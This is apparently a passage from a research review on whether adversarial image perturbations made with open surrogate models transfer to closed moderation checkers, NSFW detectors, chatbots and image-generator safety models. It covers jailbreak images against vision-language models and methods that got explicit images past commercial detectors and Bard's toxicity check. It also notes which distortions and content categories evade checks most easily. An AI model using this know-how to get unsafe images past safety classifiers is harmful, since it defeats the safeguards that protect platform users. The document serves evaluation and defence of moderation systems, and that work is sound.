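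Evidence from other tasks also suggests that variety matters. Yang and colleagues compared ensembles of four classifiers from one family with an ensemble drawn from four families. On the six of eight targets that were not members of any ensemble, the mixed ensemble succeeded with 71.9% of the images on average, compared with 55.2% to 69.9% for the single-family ensembles. The mixed ensemble beat the best single-family ensemble by only two points, so variety helped, but the quality of the surrogates still mattered.

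*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of altered images that make AI agents ignore price limits, shows that the gains from adding surrogates can shrink quickly. One surrogate gave a success rate of 13% or 16% on GPT-4o, depending on the surrogate. Two together gave 41%, three gave 43% and four gave 45%. If success rose with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, going from two to four would have added about as much as going from one to two. The paper attributes the smaller gain to two strong surrogates already capturing most of what CLIP-based models have in common. It presents these rounded figures as descriptive only.

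In the same study's preliminary comparison of image encoders, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a standard CLIP encoder, 52% on a modified CLIP and 39% to 45% on two encoders from other families. If this pattern held for moderation, images made against an ensemble of CLIP-based detectors would be about half as effective against a checker with a different encoder. The loss was much larger in RAID, where perturbations computed on CLIP detectors barely affected the ResNet ones.

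Correlated surrogates are a disadvantage only if the target differs from them. If a closed checker also uses CLIP, a single CLIP-based surrogate may be nearly enough. Gupta and colleagues found something similar with ten classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations made against one transferred well to the others, and attacking three, five or seven together made no clear difference.

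### Jailbreak images that did not transfer

Ensembles failed in another large experiment. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to make images that cause a model to comply with harmful written requests. They used more than 40 open vision-language models with different image encoders, language models and training.

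An image computed on one model always jailbroke that model, usually for many different requests, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. The researchers also built three ensembles of eight models. Each ensemble's image jailbroke all eight members, even on requests it had not been computed for, but it jailbroke no model outside the ensemble.

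The images transferred only between models that were near-copies of each other. On models that had the same starting weights and differed only in having extra training data, a transferred image raised the score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Images made using an ensemble of eight closely related models did almost as well as an attack with full access to the target model, but they failed on a related model whose training had an additional stage.

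Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the attacker has so many images to choose from that it is easy to find one that exploits accidental features of all eight surrogates. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels can take roughly 10^2,000,000 forms, compared with about 10^100 for the short strings of text that have transferred between language models. Jailbreaking eight models also took no more steps than jailbreaking one, which supports their explanation. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the image overfitted its training set of eight surrogates, which was far too small to prevent this.

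Both sets of results can be true because the tasks are different. Every competent image encoder has to capture the meaning of a cat picture, so a perturbation that moves a photograph towards "cat" in 12 encoders is likely to do so in a thirteenth. No kind of picture naturally means "comply with harmful requests", so a jailbreak image has to exploit how a particular model passes visual information to its language model.

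Gupta and colleagues found direct evidence for this. Many vision-language models have a connector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. After the connector, the representations of the same picture differed greatly between models. When the researchers skipped the encoder and connector and computed the attack directly on the language model's input, it transferred. An attacker can't do this by uploading a picture, but the result shows that the obstacle is in the connector.

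Later work has produced image jailbreaks that transfer somewhat. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, used a single surrogate but restricted the image to smooth patterns that survived rotation and resizing. On three closed models, harmful requests succeeded 32% of the time on average, compared with 20% without an attack.

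Some of those 12 points may come from the text, because the attack also changed the wording of the requests. Cui and colleagues tested the new wording separately on open models, where it succeeded on 25.5% of the requests in one collection. Adding an unrestricted image raised this to 29.9%, and adding the restricted image instead raised it to 57.6%. The restrictions therefore accounted for most of the image's effect, as the overfitting explanation predicts. However, the attack uses a patterned image made from scratch rather than a slightly altered photograph, so it does not test pixel changes that a person would overlook.

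A shared encoder does not fully explain why newer attacks succeed. In *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a jailbreak succeeded 60% of the time with CLIP as the surrogate, 55% with BLIP and 50% with SigLIP. All three models are trained on images and text.

An attack on a moderation checker could resemble either task. Making an explicit photograph look like something harmless changes what the picture appears to show, as in the GPT-4o experiments. A nudity classifier has to recognise that content, so attacks made on an ensemble have a reasonable chance of transferring to it. But adding a cat to the description isn't enough, because the perturbation has to hide the forbidden content. An attack that tries to make a vision-language model reply "safe" to any image is closer to a jailbreak, and the connector may prevent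 it from transferring.

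## Transfer tests on commercial vision services

Researchers have reported success rates from about 6% to more than 90% for transferred perturbations on commercial vision services. The tests differed in the services they targeted, the rules for counting a success, the size of the perturbations, and whether the researchers used the services' answers to improve the attack. Most of the tests used images of everyday objects. A 2023 test on Google's Bard chatbot and a 2026 test on two commercial NSFW detectors came much closer to moderation.

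### Four services and 36,000 images

*Transfer Attacks Revisited*, by Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), appears to be the largest field study. They tested Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. One task was to recognise objects from ten ImageNet classes. The other was to tell male faces from female ones, and it excluded Google, which did not offer that function.

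The researchers trained their own surrogate models, varying the architecture (ResNet, VGG or Inception), the number of layers, the training images, and whether the model started from scratch or from weights already trained on ImageNet. They combined these surrogates with nine attack methods, for 180 combinations in total. They started from 200 images per task and made 36,000 perturbed images. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.1, ten times the cap in UnsafeBench. They could see mild noise patterns at that size, and they describe the experiment as a stress test.

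When Mao and colleagues sent Rekognition a picture of a baseball, it returned "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. None of these labels is wrong, but a test that checked only the top label for "baseball" would record a mistake. So for each service and each class, the researchers read through the labels returned for unaltered pictures and chose by hand which ones to accept.

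They also ignored labels below a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Baidu and Aliyun, where many labels had low scores. They chose these thresholds to discard as many weak labels as possible without losing much accuracy on unaltered pictures. A perturbed image counted as misclassified if no acceptable label remained above the threshold.

This rule is closer to moderation than a count of changed top labels, because an attack succeeds only if every acceptable label disappears. But the results depend on the hand-made lists, since a list that is too short makes the attack look more successful than it was, and one that is too long makes it look less successful. Some lists included broad terms, so a baseball picture that lost "baseball" but kept "sports" still counted as correctly labelled. The success rate was calculated over every perturbed image sent, so an image that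 a service had failed to recognise before alteration counted as a success for the attack. Mao and colleagues discourage readers from ranking the services by these results.

The table gives error rates in per cent. The averages cover the ResNet surrogates only. The FGSM figures are estimates from the study's regression, which assumes that a method adds the same number of percentage points on every service.

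| Service | Objects, average of all methods | Objects, FGSM (estimate) | Objects, random changes | Women taken for men | Men taken for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 30 | 39.1 | | |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 26 | 36.7 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 14 | 16.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 14 | 25.4 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The low averages are poor evidence that AWS and Aliyun were safe, because they reflect an attacker who chooses a surrogate and a method at random. A better choice causes many more errors. FGSM, which takes a single step, beat the many-step PGD by seven points. Its lead over methods that look for the smallest change able to fool the surrogate was about twelve points. The gaps were wider with VGG surrogates. For FGSM on the best VGG surrogate, the regression implies an error rate of about 45% on Google and 29% on AWS.

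The choice of service explained 64.5% of the variation in the object results, the attack method about 24%, and all aspects of the surrogate's training combined about 1%.

### Laboratory rules that failed in the field

Mao and colleagues found no surrogate architecture that was best overall, although earlier laboratory work had suggested that VGG models were. Their finding doesn't conflict with RAID or with the bicycle and pet experiments, where transfer was strongest between related models. Those researchers knew the architecture of every target, whereas Mao and colleagues averaged over four services of unknown design, and a surrogate that resembles one service may not resemble another.

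Surrogate size had no consistent effect either. Demontis and colleagues recommended simple surrogates, but in the object task ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well. Among the VGG models, the one with 16 layers beat those with 11, 13 and 19 by about eight points. Only the gender task favoured the smallest ResNet. However, Mao and colleagues defined simplicity by the number of layers and parameters, while Demontis and colleagues defined it by how much a model's loss varies.

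The four services had similar accuracy on unaltered images, but their error rates under attack differed by a factor of more than three, and ranking them by accuracy gave a different order from ranking them by error rate under attack. A moderation company's accuracy figures therefore do not predict how well its service would handle perturbed images.

The results for surrogates pretrained on ImageNet are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a good surrogate resembles its target. Pretraining made the surrogates about 5% more accurate, which should have brought them closer to the commercial models. In the object task, it lowered the misclassification rate by about two points but raised, by about the same amount, the rate at which a service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. If similarity were a single quantity, both rates should have moved in the same direction. Mao and colleagues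 conclude that similarity is extremely hard to define.

The gender task, like moderation, has two possible answers and two kinds of error. Baidu misclassified men as women much more often than women as men, while Aliyun did the opposite, so a single robustness figure can hide which error a service is more prone to.

### Random changes did just as well

For the "random changes" column, Mao and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, without using gradients, and tried again up to 1,000 times until the result fooled the surrogate. On all four services, these images caused more errors than the computed perturbations did on average. They also caused more errors than estimated for FGSM, although FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the same amount.

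Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that the total length of a perturbation matters more than the cap on each pixel. Across the attack methods, the correlation between length and misclassification rate was above 0.8. After they controlled for length, the largest change to any single pixel value was almost unrelated to success.

Much of what the study counts as transfer may be ordinary sensitivity to heavy noise. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017) had already reported that adding enough noise always made the service return irrelevant labels or miss a face. The study's random changes don't isolate the effect of noise, because the researchers kept trying until the surrogate failed, which may favour images that are fragile for every model. The researchers did find that images the surrogate misclassified before any alteration made better attacks.

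In UnsafeBench, random noise at a tenth of this size had almost no effect on the conventional detectors, so the cloud results can't be extrapolated to perturbations that small.

### How other tests passed 90%

Two years earlier, *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (Goodman, 2020) had reported success rates above 90% on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. The test used 100 pictures of cats and counted an attack as successful if the top label was anything but "cat". Goodman also fitted the surrogate to each service by retraining the last layer of a ResNet on the service's labels for the same pictures that the attack then altered.

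The counting rule favours the attack on Microsoft's service because it counts images the service mislabelled before any alteration. The service correctly labelled only 58 of the 100 unaltered cat images, so an attack that did nothing would have scored 42%. The other three services recognised at least 97, so the rule makes little difference to their scores.

In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) attacked 100 images that Google Cloud Vision had labelled correctly. They changed the top label of 91 of them while altering each pixel value by at most 12/255, a little under five times UnsafeBench's limit. They needed an average of 2.9 queries per image.

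The method starts with an ordinary ensemble attack on 20 open classifiers, called surrogates, all weighted equally. If the first altered image fails, the attacker makes two new versions, one with slightly more weight on one surrogate and one with slightly less. The attacker sends both to the service, keeps the one that misleads it more, and repeats the process with the next surrogate. The search needs few queries because it adjusts only 20 weights instead of hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

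The 91% therefore combines images that succeeded at once with images that succeeded after feedback, so it is not a pure transfer rate. Feedback can raise the success rate a great deal. In a laboratory test on an open model, where the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, success rose from 54% on the first query to 96% within 50 queries.

How realistic it is for an attacker to query the moderation model depends on the platform. Someone uploading to a site may learn only whether the picture appeared. But if the site uses a moderation API that anyone can rent, an attacker can open an account and test images there. Attackers don't strictly need confidence scores. Cai and colleagues used open surrogate models to prepare a series of perturbations, then tried them one by one on six models that returned only a label. The attack fooled five of them almost every time. On the sixth, a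 large vision transformer with little in common with most of the surrogates, the success rate rose from 18% on the first attempt to 63%.

The top-label rule makes a bigger difference. Google's service typically returns ten labels, and an attack counts as successful if the first one changes, even if the correct label is now second. Suppose a service rates a photograph 92% for nudity and 90% for "person", and a perturbation lowers the nudity score to 88%. The top label is now "person", so the attack would count as a success, but a platform that blocks nudity scores above 50% would still block the picture.

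*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes a test on Baidu Cloud that used one surrogate and added a stricter rule, which counted how often the correct label dropped out of the top five. The paper's method beat its rivals by at least 5% under both rules, but with 60 images that lead could be as small as three images.

Moderation services may also use more than a classifier. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) describes commercial detectors of pornography and violence as combining classification with object detection, image segmentation and sometimes human judgement. An adversarial image that fools the classifier can therefore still be blocked at another stage.

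### Bard's face and toxicity detectors

In September 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues tested Google's chatbot Bard, renamed Gemini in 2024, in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* Bard had one check that refused pictures containing faces and another that refused violent, bloody or pornographic pictures. The researchers could access both checks only through the chatbot.

They first tried to make Bard misdescribe 100 ordinary photographs. Using three open image encoders, including CLIP, as surrogates, they perturbed each picture to move its embedding as far as possible from the original. With the perturbation capped at 16/255, Bard got the main object wrong in 22% of the pictures, compared with none of the originals. In a smaller trial on 20 photographs, where each picture accounts for five percentage points, single surrogates succeeded 0% to 5% of the time, pairs 10%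 to 15%, and all three together 20%.

The same 100 altered images misled GPT-4V 45% of the time and Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, 86% of the time. Microsoft's Bing Chat misdescribed 26% and rejected another 30% because it detected noise in them. An attacker trying to pass a safety check fails if the image is rejected, so a stronger perturbation isn't always better. In an earlier test on Bard, Chen and colleagues found that combining two attack methods led to substantially more refusals than using one of them alone.

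Dong and colleagues attacked the face check using three open face detectors as surrogates. Of 100 high-resolution portraits, only 4% got through at a perturbation cap of 16/255 and 7% at 32/255. Of 100 smaller photographs of celebrities, 8% and 38% got through at the same caps. The researchers suggest that low resolution makes the attack easier, although the two collections may differ in other ways.

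Bard's toxicity check did worse. Dong and colleagues collected 100 violent, bloody or pornographic images and altered them using the same three encoders and 16/255 cap as in the description test. Bard accepted 36 of them. The researchers did not use an open NSFW detector as a surrogate because they reasoned that disturbing the encoder would be enough. Croce and colleagues later found this to be true for most explicit images on LAION's detector.

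This is direct evidence that perturbations computed on open encoders can get images past a closed safety check run by a major company. The 36% figure is less certain. With 100 images, sampling error alone gives a range of about 27% to 46%. Dong and colleagues do not report how many of the original images Bard rejected, how the 36% splits between violence and pornography, or how random noise of the same size would have performed. Some images may also have passed because the perturbation made their content harder for both the chatbot and the safety check to recognize, though Bard still described the harmful scene correctly in at least some cases.

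Surrogates built for the right task did surprisingly poorly. At the same cap, dedicated face detectors got 4% to 8% of faces past the face check, while general encoders got 36% of toxic pictures past the toxicity check. This is only a hint, because the two checks may differ in difficulty, but it doesn't support the idea that an attacker needs an open NSFW detector to evade a closed one.

### Two commercial NSFW detectors in 2026

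Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. They chose ten explicit photographs that two commercial NSFW detection services both flagged, with average confidence of 99.5% and 98.4%. Neither service belongs to Google, Amazon or OpenAI. The researchers then made ten altered versions of each photograph, using open CLIP models as surrogates to move the embeddings towards those of harmless objects. Both services classified all 100 versions as neutral, with average confidence above 90%.

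The transfer rate was 100% among the images that the services had caught before alteration. Each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, half the limit that Dong and colleagues had used on Bard. Zhang and colleagues chose projected gradient descent (PGD) on an ensemble of models, a combination that researchers had described a decade earlier, to show how little skill an attacker needs.

The 100 altered images came from only ten photographs, and versions of the same photograph are likely to succeed or fail together. Ten successes out of ten would not be unusual even if the true rate across photographs were about 75%. The researchers also chose the source and target images by hand. They describe no noise control, but that matters less here than in the study of four cloud services. The detectors were almost certain about the originals, so noise of this size is unlikely to have changed every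 verdict, let alone produced such confident wrong ones.

The larger uncertainty is which models the two services use. If both use a CLIP encoder, the result is expected from RAID's findings. If they use something unrelated, the result is much more worrying for the rest of the industry. In RAID's own small commercial test, one service missed every altered image and another still caught most of them, which is a reason not to generalise from two services.

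Results also varied widely among chatbots. Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of famous historical events so that their embeddings moved towards that of the phrase "fake news", then asked each chatbot whether the events were real. Given the same images, Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake 37.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5%, and a Gemini 3 model 100%.

Another test used portraits of ten public figures, altered so that models would mistake one person for another. Four models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases but named the intended one in only 22% to 54%. So hiding what a picture showed was easier than making the models see something specific, which favours someone evading moderation. When asked whether the altered explicit photographs were suitable for social media, ChatGPT approved them.

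Given these results, the 2022 averages of 6% to 23% are a poor estimate of the present risk. Both the services and the attacks have changed since then. Mao and colleagues used single classifiers that they had trained on small datasets, while Zhang and colleagues used several encoders trained on huge collections of captioned images. Those encoders are probably more similar to the models companies now run. However, none of these researchers sent unsafe pictures altered with surrogates to SafeSearch, Rekognition's moderation labels or omni-moderation, so the rates for those three services could be close to zero or close to 100%.

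Zhang and colleagues found that images with prominent text were much harder to disguise, probably because the models read the words. When they altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. For pictures of medicine boxes, they had to raise the cap to 32/255, and even then the models often repeated the original wording. A hateful meme with a slogan across it may therefore be harder to get past a vision-language checker than a nude photograph.

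## Audits of moderation APIs without surrogates

When a closed checker passes an image altered using a surrogate, the surrogate may not have helped, because the checker might pass many images after any distortion of that size. Audits without surrogates measure how often ordinary distortion changes a checker's decision. Other tests measure how much unaltered unsafe material the checkers miss.

### The 2026 audit of three services

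In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to omni-moderation, Rekognition and SafeSearch. They altered images in seven simple ways: three fixed colour changes, two kinds of blur and two kinds of random noise. These changes don't require gradients or knowledge of the service.

All three services cover pornography, so the researchers compared them on 1,000 images drawn at random from a collection of more than 500,000 pornographic and ordinary pictures. Before any alteration, OpenAI's service let through 88 of the 1,000, Amazon's 38 and Google's 15. The researchers excluded these images. They did not use the collection's labels, so a disagreement between those labels and a company's policy could not count as a successful attack.

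The most effective colour change altered 44% of decisions at one service and 6% to 8% at the other two. The other two colour changes altered at most about 4% at any service. A person can still recognise the content after all three changes, so the 44% suggests a weakness specific to that one service rather than a general difficulty with recoloured images.

Strong enough blur or noise ruins any image, so the researchers limited the distortion with a standard similarity score, which compares the structure of two images at several scales and equals 1 when they are identical. For each image and type of distortion, they tested the strongest version that stayed above a chosen score. At a moderate limit, one kind of noise changed 30%, 32% and 46% of decisions at the three services.

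Noise this strong is easy to see and far heavier than the perturbations in most transfer tests, so we can't infer from the audit how many images would pass SafeSearch after random changes of, say, 8/255. The audit does show that these services sometimes reverse a decision for reasons unrelated to any surrogate, so a transfer test on them needs its own random-noise control.

The researchers also tested omni-moderation by raising the strength of noise and blur step by step, with no limit on how much the image could change. An image counted as a success if it passed at any strength, even if little of the picture was left. One kind of noise got all 912 flagged pornographic images through, and the other got 99.6% through. The two kinds of blur got 86% and 89% through.

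For both kinds of noise, the typical image first passed moderation at about 40% of the maximum strength tested. That percentage depends on the maximum the researchers chose, so it can't be compared with figures from other audits.

### Differences between kinds of content

Alecci and colleagues ran the broader tests only on omni-moderation, because it is free and the other two services charge for queries. They added UnsafeBench's pictures in the sexual, violence and self-harm categories, along with Hateful Memes, a collection of memes whose meaning often depends on both the picture and the text on it.

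| Collection | Images sent | Flagged before alteration | Decisions altered by the fixed colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic images | 1,000 | 912 | 1.3–8.1% |
| UnsafeBench, three categories | 3,010 | 704 | 16.3–34.7% |
| Hateful Memes | 11,605 | 1,337 | 13.6–21.5% |

The same colour change that altered 8.1% of decisions on pornography altered 34.7% on UnsafeBench. One likely reason is that the pornographic images were blatant and scored far above the threshold, while UnsafeBench contains many borderline pictures. UnsafeBench also contains safe pictures in every category, so the 2,306 unaltered images that omni-moderation passed are not all misses.

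The meme result doesn't show how well omni-moderation recognises hateful memes, though the researchers present it as a test of whether the service can combine words and pictures. They sent each meme as an image alone, and omni-moderation always scores such images zero for hate and harassment. The 1,337 flags must therefore have come from the sexual, violence or self-harm categories, and a meme that passed after recolouring had escaped one of those.

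Within UnsafeBench, self-harm images were the easiest to get past omni-moderation, averaged over all seven distortions. Sexual images came next, and violent ones were the hardest at most similarity limits. The paper doesn't establish why. If self-harm images typically score closer to the threshold, the ordering may reflect weak detection even before distortion, and computed perturbations would probably also work better on them.

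The order may be different for other services. In 2019, Li and colleagues tested the pornography detectors of five cloud platforms and found that ordinary image processing could get nearly every image past each of them, though they increased the strength of some distortions until the images got through. Another of their attacks, which changed a limited number of pixels, fooled Google's pornography detector 59% of the time and its violence detector 8% of the time. For Baidu, the rates were 13% for pornography and 88% for violence.

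Alecci and colleagues warn against applying their results to all moderation systems or all unsafe content. They tested no open detectors, and their collections may not match each company's policy. They compared companies only on pornography, so the comparison doesn't show which service is safest for violence or self-harm.

### Unsafe images that pass without any alteration

The 1.5% to 8.8% of pornographic images that the three services missed is probably near the low end of what a platform would experience, because a picture in which a naked body fills the frame is easy to detect. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined harder cases in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* by generating 36,000 unsafe images and varying the harmless parts of the scene. For example, most classifiers easily block a nude person in an empty scene but may miss one among clothed people.

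Depending on the classifier, 4.1% to 36% of the nude and sexual images in this set passed with no perturbation. The classifiers included GPT-4o and Gemini, which are general models rather than dedicated moderation services, so the range is not an estimate for omni-moderation or SafeSearch. The images were also collected to expose this weakness, and pictures like them could be a much smaller share of real uploads.

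Xie and colleagues then used the failures to train a language model to rewrite prompts it had not seen before. Images from the rewritten prompts were up to six times as likely to evade detection. This kind of attack adds no perturbation, so random noise cannot serve as a control. The relevant comparison is between two scenes with the same unsafe content.

Miss rates also depend heavily on the category of image. *SafeVision* (2025), which introduces a new guard model, reports that Microsoft's Azure moderation service caught 88% of the sexual images, 65% of the self-harm images and 61% of the violent images in its test collections. Azure caught none of the images of weapons, gunmen or cigarettes, which the paper attributes to a lack of training on that content. In the same test, Q16 caught 77% of the self-harm images but only 6.5% of the sexual ones. If a researcher tested an attack on Q16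 with those sexual images and didn't first remove the ones it already missed, an attack that did nothing would appear to succeed about 94% of the time.

Moderation systems also miss harmful AI-generated images. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had eight people label 1,500 images from five open generators, then compared those labels with the verdicts of moderation systems including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The systems were usually right when they flagged an image, but they missed a substantial share of the harmful ones. Part of the shortfall arose because the main analysis counted even mildly harmful images as unsafe. The images also included hateful scenes and stereotypes, and OpenAI's service does not check images for hate.

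Removing missed images from a transfer test only partly corrects the results. If a checker misses 36% of a collection, many of the images it catches are probably borderline too, which raises the transfer rate. Results would be easier to compare if studies reported the checker's scores on the original images, where the service provides them.

### How much the computed perturbation adds

Suppose a service flags 1,000 unaltered images. When a perturbation computed on a surrogate is added, 220 of them pass. When random noise of equal size is added instead, 150 pass. The computed perturbation produces a pass rate 7 percentage points higher than noise does (22% versus 15%), so about two-thirds of the apparent transfer would have happened without a surrogate.

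A platform has reason to worry about all 220 images, since it doesn't matter to viewers why an image got through. But only the 7 points measure transfer, which is how much an attacker gained from having the open model, and so how much protection the company loses when its checker resembles one.

The 150 images that pass with random noise may not all be among the 220 that pass with the computed perturbation. Suppose 120 images pass under both treatments, 30 pass only with random noise, and 100 pass only with the computed perturbation. The difference is still 70 images, but the computed perturbation got 100 images past moderation that this noise did not. Some of those 100 might pass with a different draw of noise, so researchers should repeat the control several times.

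Recording results for each image also allows a better estimate of the uncertainty. Let n be the number of images, b the number that pass only with the computed perturbation, and c the number that pass only with noise. The standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 100, c = 30 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 9 points. With the same proportions but only 100 images, the interval is about 0 to 14 points. A test on 100 images, the number used in the Bard experiment, could therefore miss a modest transfer effect even if it included a noise control.

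Random noise used as a control can have the same cap, ε, as the adversarial perturbation and still be smaller overall. Attacks such as FGSM move nearly every pixel value by the full ε. If the control draws each change evenly between −ε and ε, the typical change is only ε/√3, or about 0.58ε, so the noise has little more than half the overall length (L2 norm). Mao and colleagues found that length predicted errors on cloud services much better than the cap did, so this control would exaggerate the computed perturbation's advantage over random noise. Moving each value up or down by the full ε at random removes the difference in length.

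Even this random-noise control does not match the texture of the computed perturbation. Random noise is grainy, so resizing may weaken it more. Researchers could test for this by swapping computed perturbations between images, which would keep the size and texture similar. However, some perturbations work on many images, so comparing against this second control could understate a real effect.

The noise control also has to get as many attempts as the computed images. If a researcher sends ten computed versions of an image and counts the image as passed when any one succeeds, the control should get ten attempts too.

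UnsafeBench showed that open detectors barely react to small random noise, and in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) even moderate noise lowered NudeNet's confidence only from 0.77 to 0.68. The noise control might therefore be unnecessary for small perturbations on closed checkers too. But auditors would need to measure this on each service, because companies disclose too little about their models for anyone to assume that they behave like open ones.

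*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested two commercial detectors of AI-generated images, Sightengine and Hive, with ordinary distortions (blur, a light spot and JPEG compression) and with a targeted edit that restores the fine-grained statistics of a picture's background. Sightengine stayed at least 69% accurate and Hive at least 88% under the ordinary distortions, but the targeted edit reduced both to about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. General damage to the image therefore can't explain the whole drop.

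But blur had a large effect that the 69% does not show. Sightengine recognised only 41% of the AI-generated images after blurring, and its overall accuracy held up because it rarely mistook photographs for AI images. A noise control for moderation should therefore report missed images and false alarms separately.

### Layered checks and human review

Alecci and colleagues conclude that a platform should not rely on one of these services as its only barrier. They recommend combining several signals, testing the system regularly with realistic distortions, and sending uncertain or high-risk images to further automated checks or to people. OpenAI also advises treating scores as signals rather than automatic decisions.

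A second checker helps less if it fails on the same images as the first. The colour change altered 44%, 8% and 6% of decisions at the three services. If their failures were unrelated, only about 0.2% of images would get past all three (0.44 × 0.08 × 0.06). If every image that fooled the most resistant service also fooled the other two, 6% would. The audit gives only a separate rate for each service, so the true figure could be anywhere in that range, or below 0.2% if the services tended to fail on different images.

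Two services that fail independently under noise may still fail together under a perturbation computed on a surrogate, if both use the encoder it was made for. A platform testing its moderation layers should therefore use computed perturbations as well as ordinary distortions, and count how many images get past every layer.

Filtering images before checking them is another possible layer of defense. In 2017, *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* reported that a noise filter made Google's service return mostly the same answers for noisy images as for the originals. Li and colleagues found less consistent results in 2019. A filter cut the success rate of one kind of noise against pornography detectors from 100% to 7% or 8% on two platforms, but left it at 100% on a third. With another kind of noise, the same filter raised the success rate on one platform from 3% to 42%.

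A filter can backfire because it also distorts the picture, and blur was one of the distortions that got images past omni-moderation. It is safer to check both the upload and the filtered copy, and to hold the image if either is flagged. This can't lower the number of unsafe images caught, but it doubles the number of checks and may cause more false alarms.

Human reviewers can use context that a classifier lacks. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence, though many platforms would allow it. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found similar cases among posts that had received a label but that annotators judged safe, including film stills, album covers and body art that resembled self-harm.

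People can review only a small part of what a large platform receives. Suppose a platform gets a million images a day and sends the 2% with uncertain scores to reviewers. At 30 seconds each, those 20,000 images take about 167 hours of work a day. The Bluesky study notes that moderators usually see only content someone has reported or the system has surfaced, so harmful posts can go unlabelled until a user complains.

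Human review of uncertain cases also catches some failures better than others. If noise lowers an image's score from 0.9 to 0.45 on a service with a threshold of 0.5, a review band from 0.3 to 0.7 will catch it. But Zhang and colleagues fooled two commercial NSFW detectors into classifying altered photographs as neutral with average confidence above 90%, so those images would not have entered a queue for uncertain cases. To find such errors, a platform would also need to review a random sample of the images its checker passed with high confidence, and rely on user reports for the rest.

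The platform must also decide what happens when a check fails to run. OpenAI warns that when it moderates a generated response, the result can contain an error instead of scores. If the software treats a missing score as a pass, even an unaltered image can skip that check.

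## Checkers inside commercial image generators

Anyone with an account can send a picture to a moderation API and read the verdict. A checker inside a commercial image generator is harder to test, because it is one stage of a longer process and the user learns only whether a picture arrives. None of the commercial tests by Mao, Cai, Dong or Zhang and their colleagues measured such a checker. Those tests therefore don't show how often a perturbation computed on an open detector would get past the checker in a commercial generator, which is the most direct form of the question.

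The closest evidence comes from chatbots. Bard's toxicity check failed to block some altered pictures, but it screened images that users uploaded for description. ChatGPT rated altered explicit photographs as acceptable for social media when Zhang and colleagues asked it to assess them, but OpenAI's image generator relies on a separate safety model, which may classify the same photographs differently.

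### What the companies disclose

OpenAI launched its latest image generator on 4 November 2026. In OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the company reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for the new model, meaning a document about its tests and safeguards. The cards for the two versions before it, Images 2.0 and 2.5, describe nearly the same sequence of checks:

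1. Before generation, a text check reads the request and refuses it if it breaks the rules. OpenAI calls this an "upstream refusal", although a separate check makes the decision and not the image generator.
2. A safety model examines the text and any uploaded pictures that are about to go into the generator, and can stop the process there.
3. The generator draws the picture. It may turn a harmful request into a harmless image.
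4. The same safety model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

Only the second and fourth steps involve an image checker. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the safety model as multimodal and trained to reason about content policies. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* adds that the model also reasons about the intent of the prompt, and that the system now analyses uploads and prompts together to catch malicious edits.

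This makes the checker a vision-language model, closer to a guard model than to NudeNet or the Stable Diffusion checker. The experiments in which images made using CLIP ensembles changed GPT-4o's descriptions are therefore more relevant to it than transfer between small classifiers. But those experiments didn't require the altered image to look harmless, and the checker also receives the user's request. If the request mentions nudity, altering the pixels to hide the nudity may not be enough to fool the checker.

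For Sora 2, a 2025 video generator, OpenAI ran safety models on audio transcripts and written scene descriptions as well as frames. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the checks on finished videos combined classifiers for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with a custom-trained reasoning model. OpenAI intended these checks to catch violations that had got past the earlier checks on prompts.

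The video company Runway compares everything users upload with databases of known CSAM, and runs a classifier to find material that the databases don't contain. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* also describes classifiers that look for attempts to create such content. The database comparison uses hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file or picture, to look for particular known images. A perturbation may fool the classifier but leave the fingerprint close enough for a match, or prevent a match without fooling the classifier. A transfer test on a classifier therefore doesn't show whether an image would also evade the hash comparison.

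### Where a perturbation could enter

Users can add a perturbation only to the pictures they upload. The safety model at the second step checks the uploaded picture with the perturbation intact, apart from any resizing or compression. If the picture passes, the generator produces a new image from it. The model at the fourth step then checks the new image, most of whose pixels no longer carry the perturbation.

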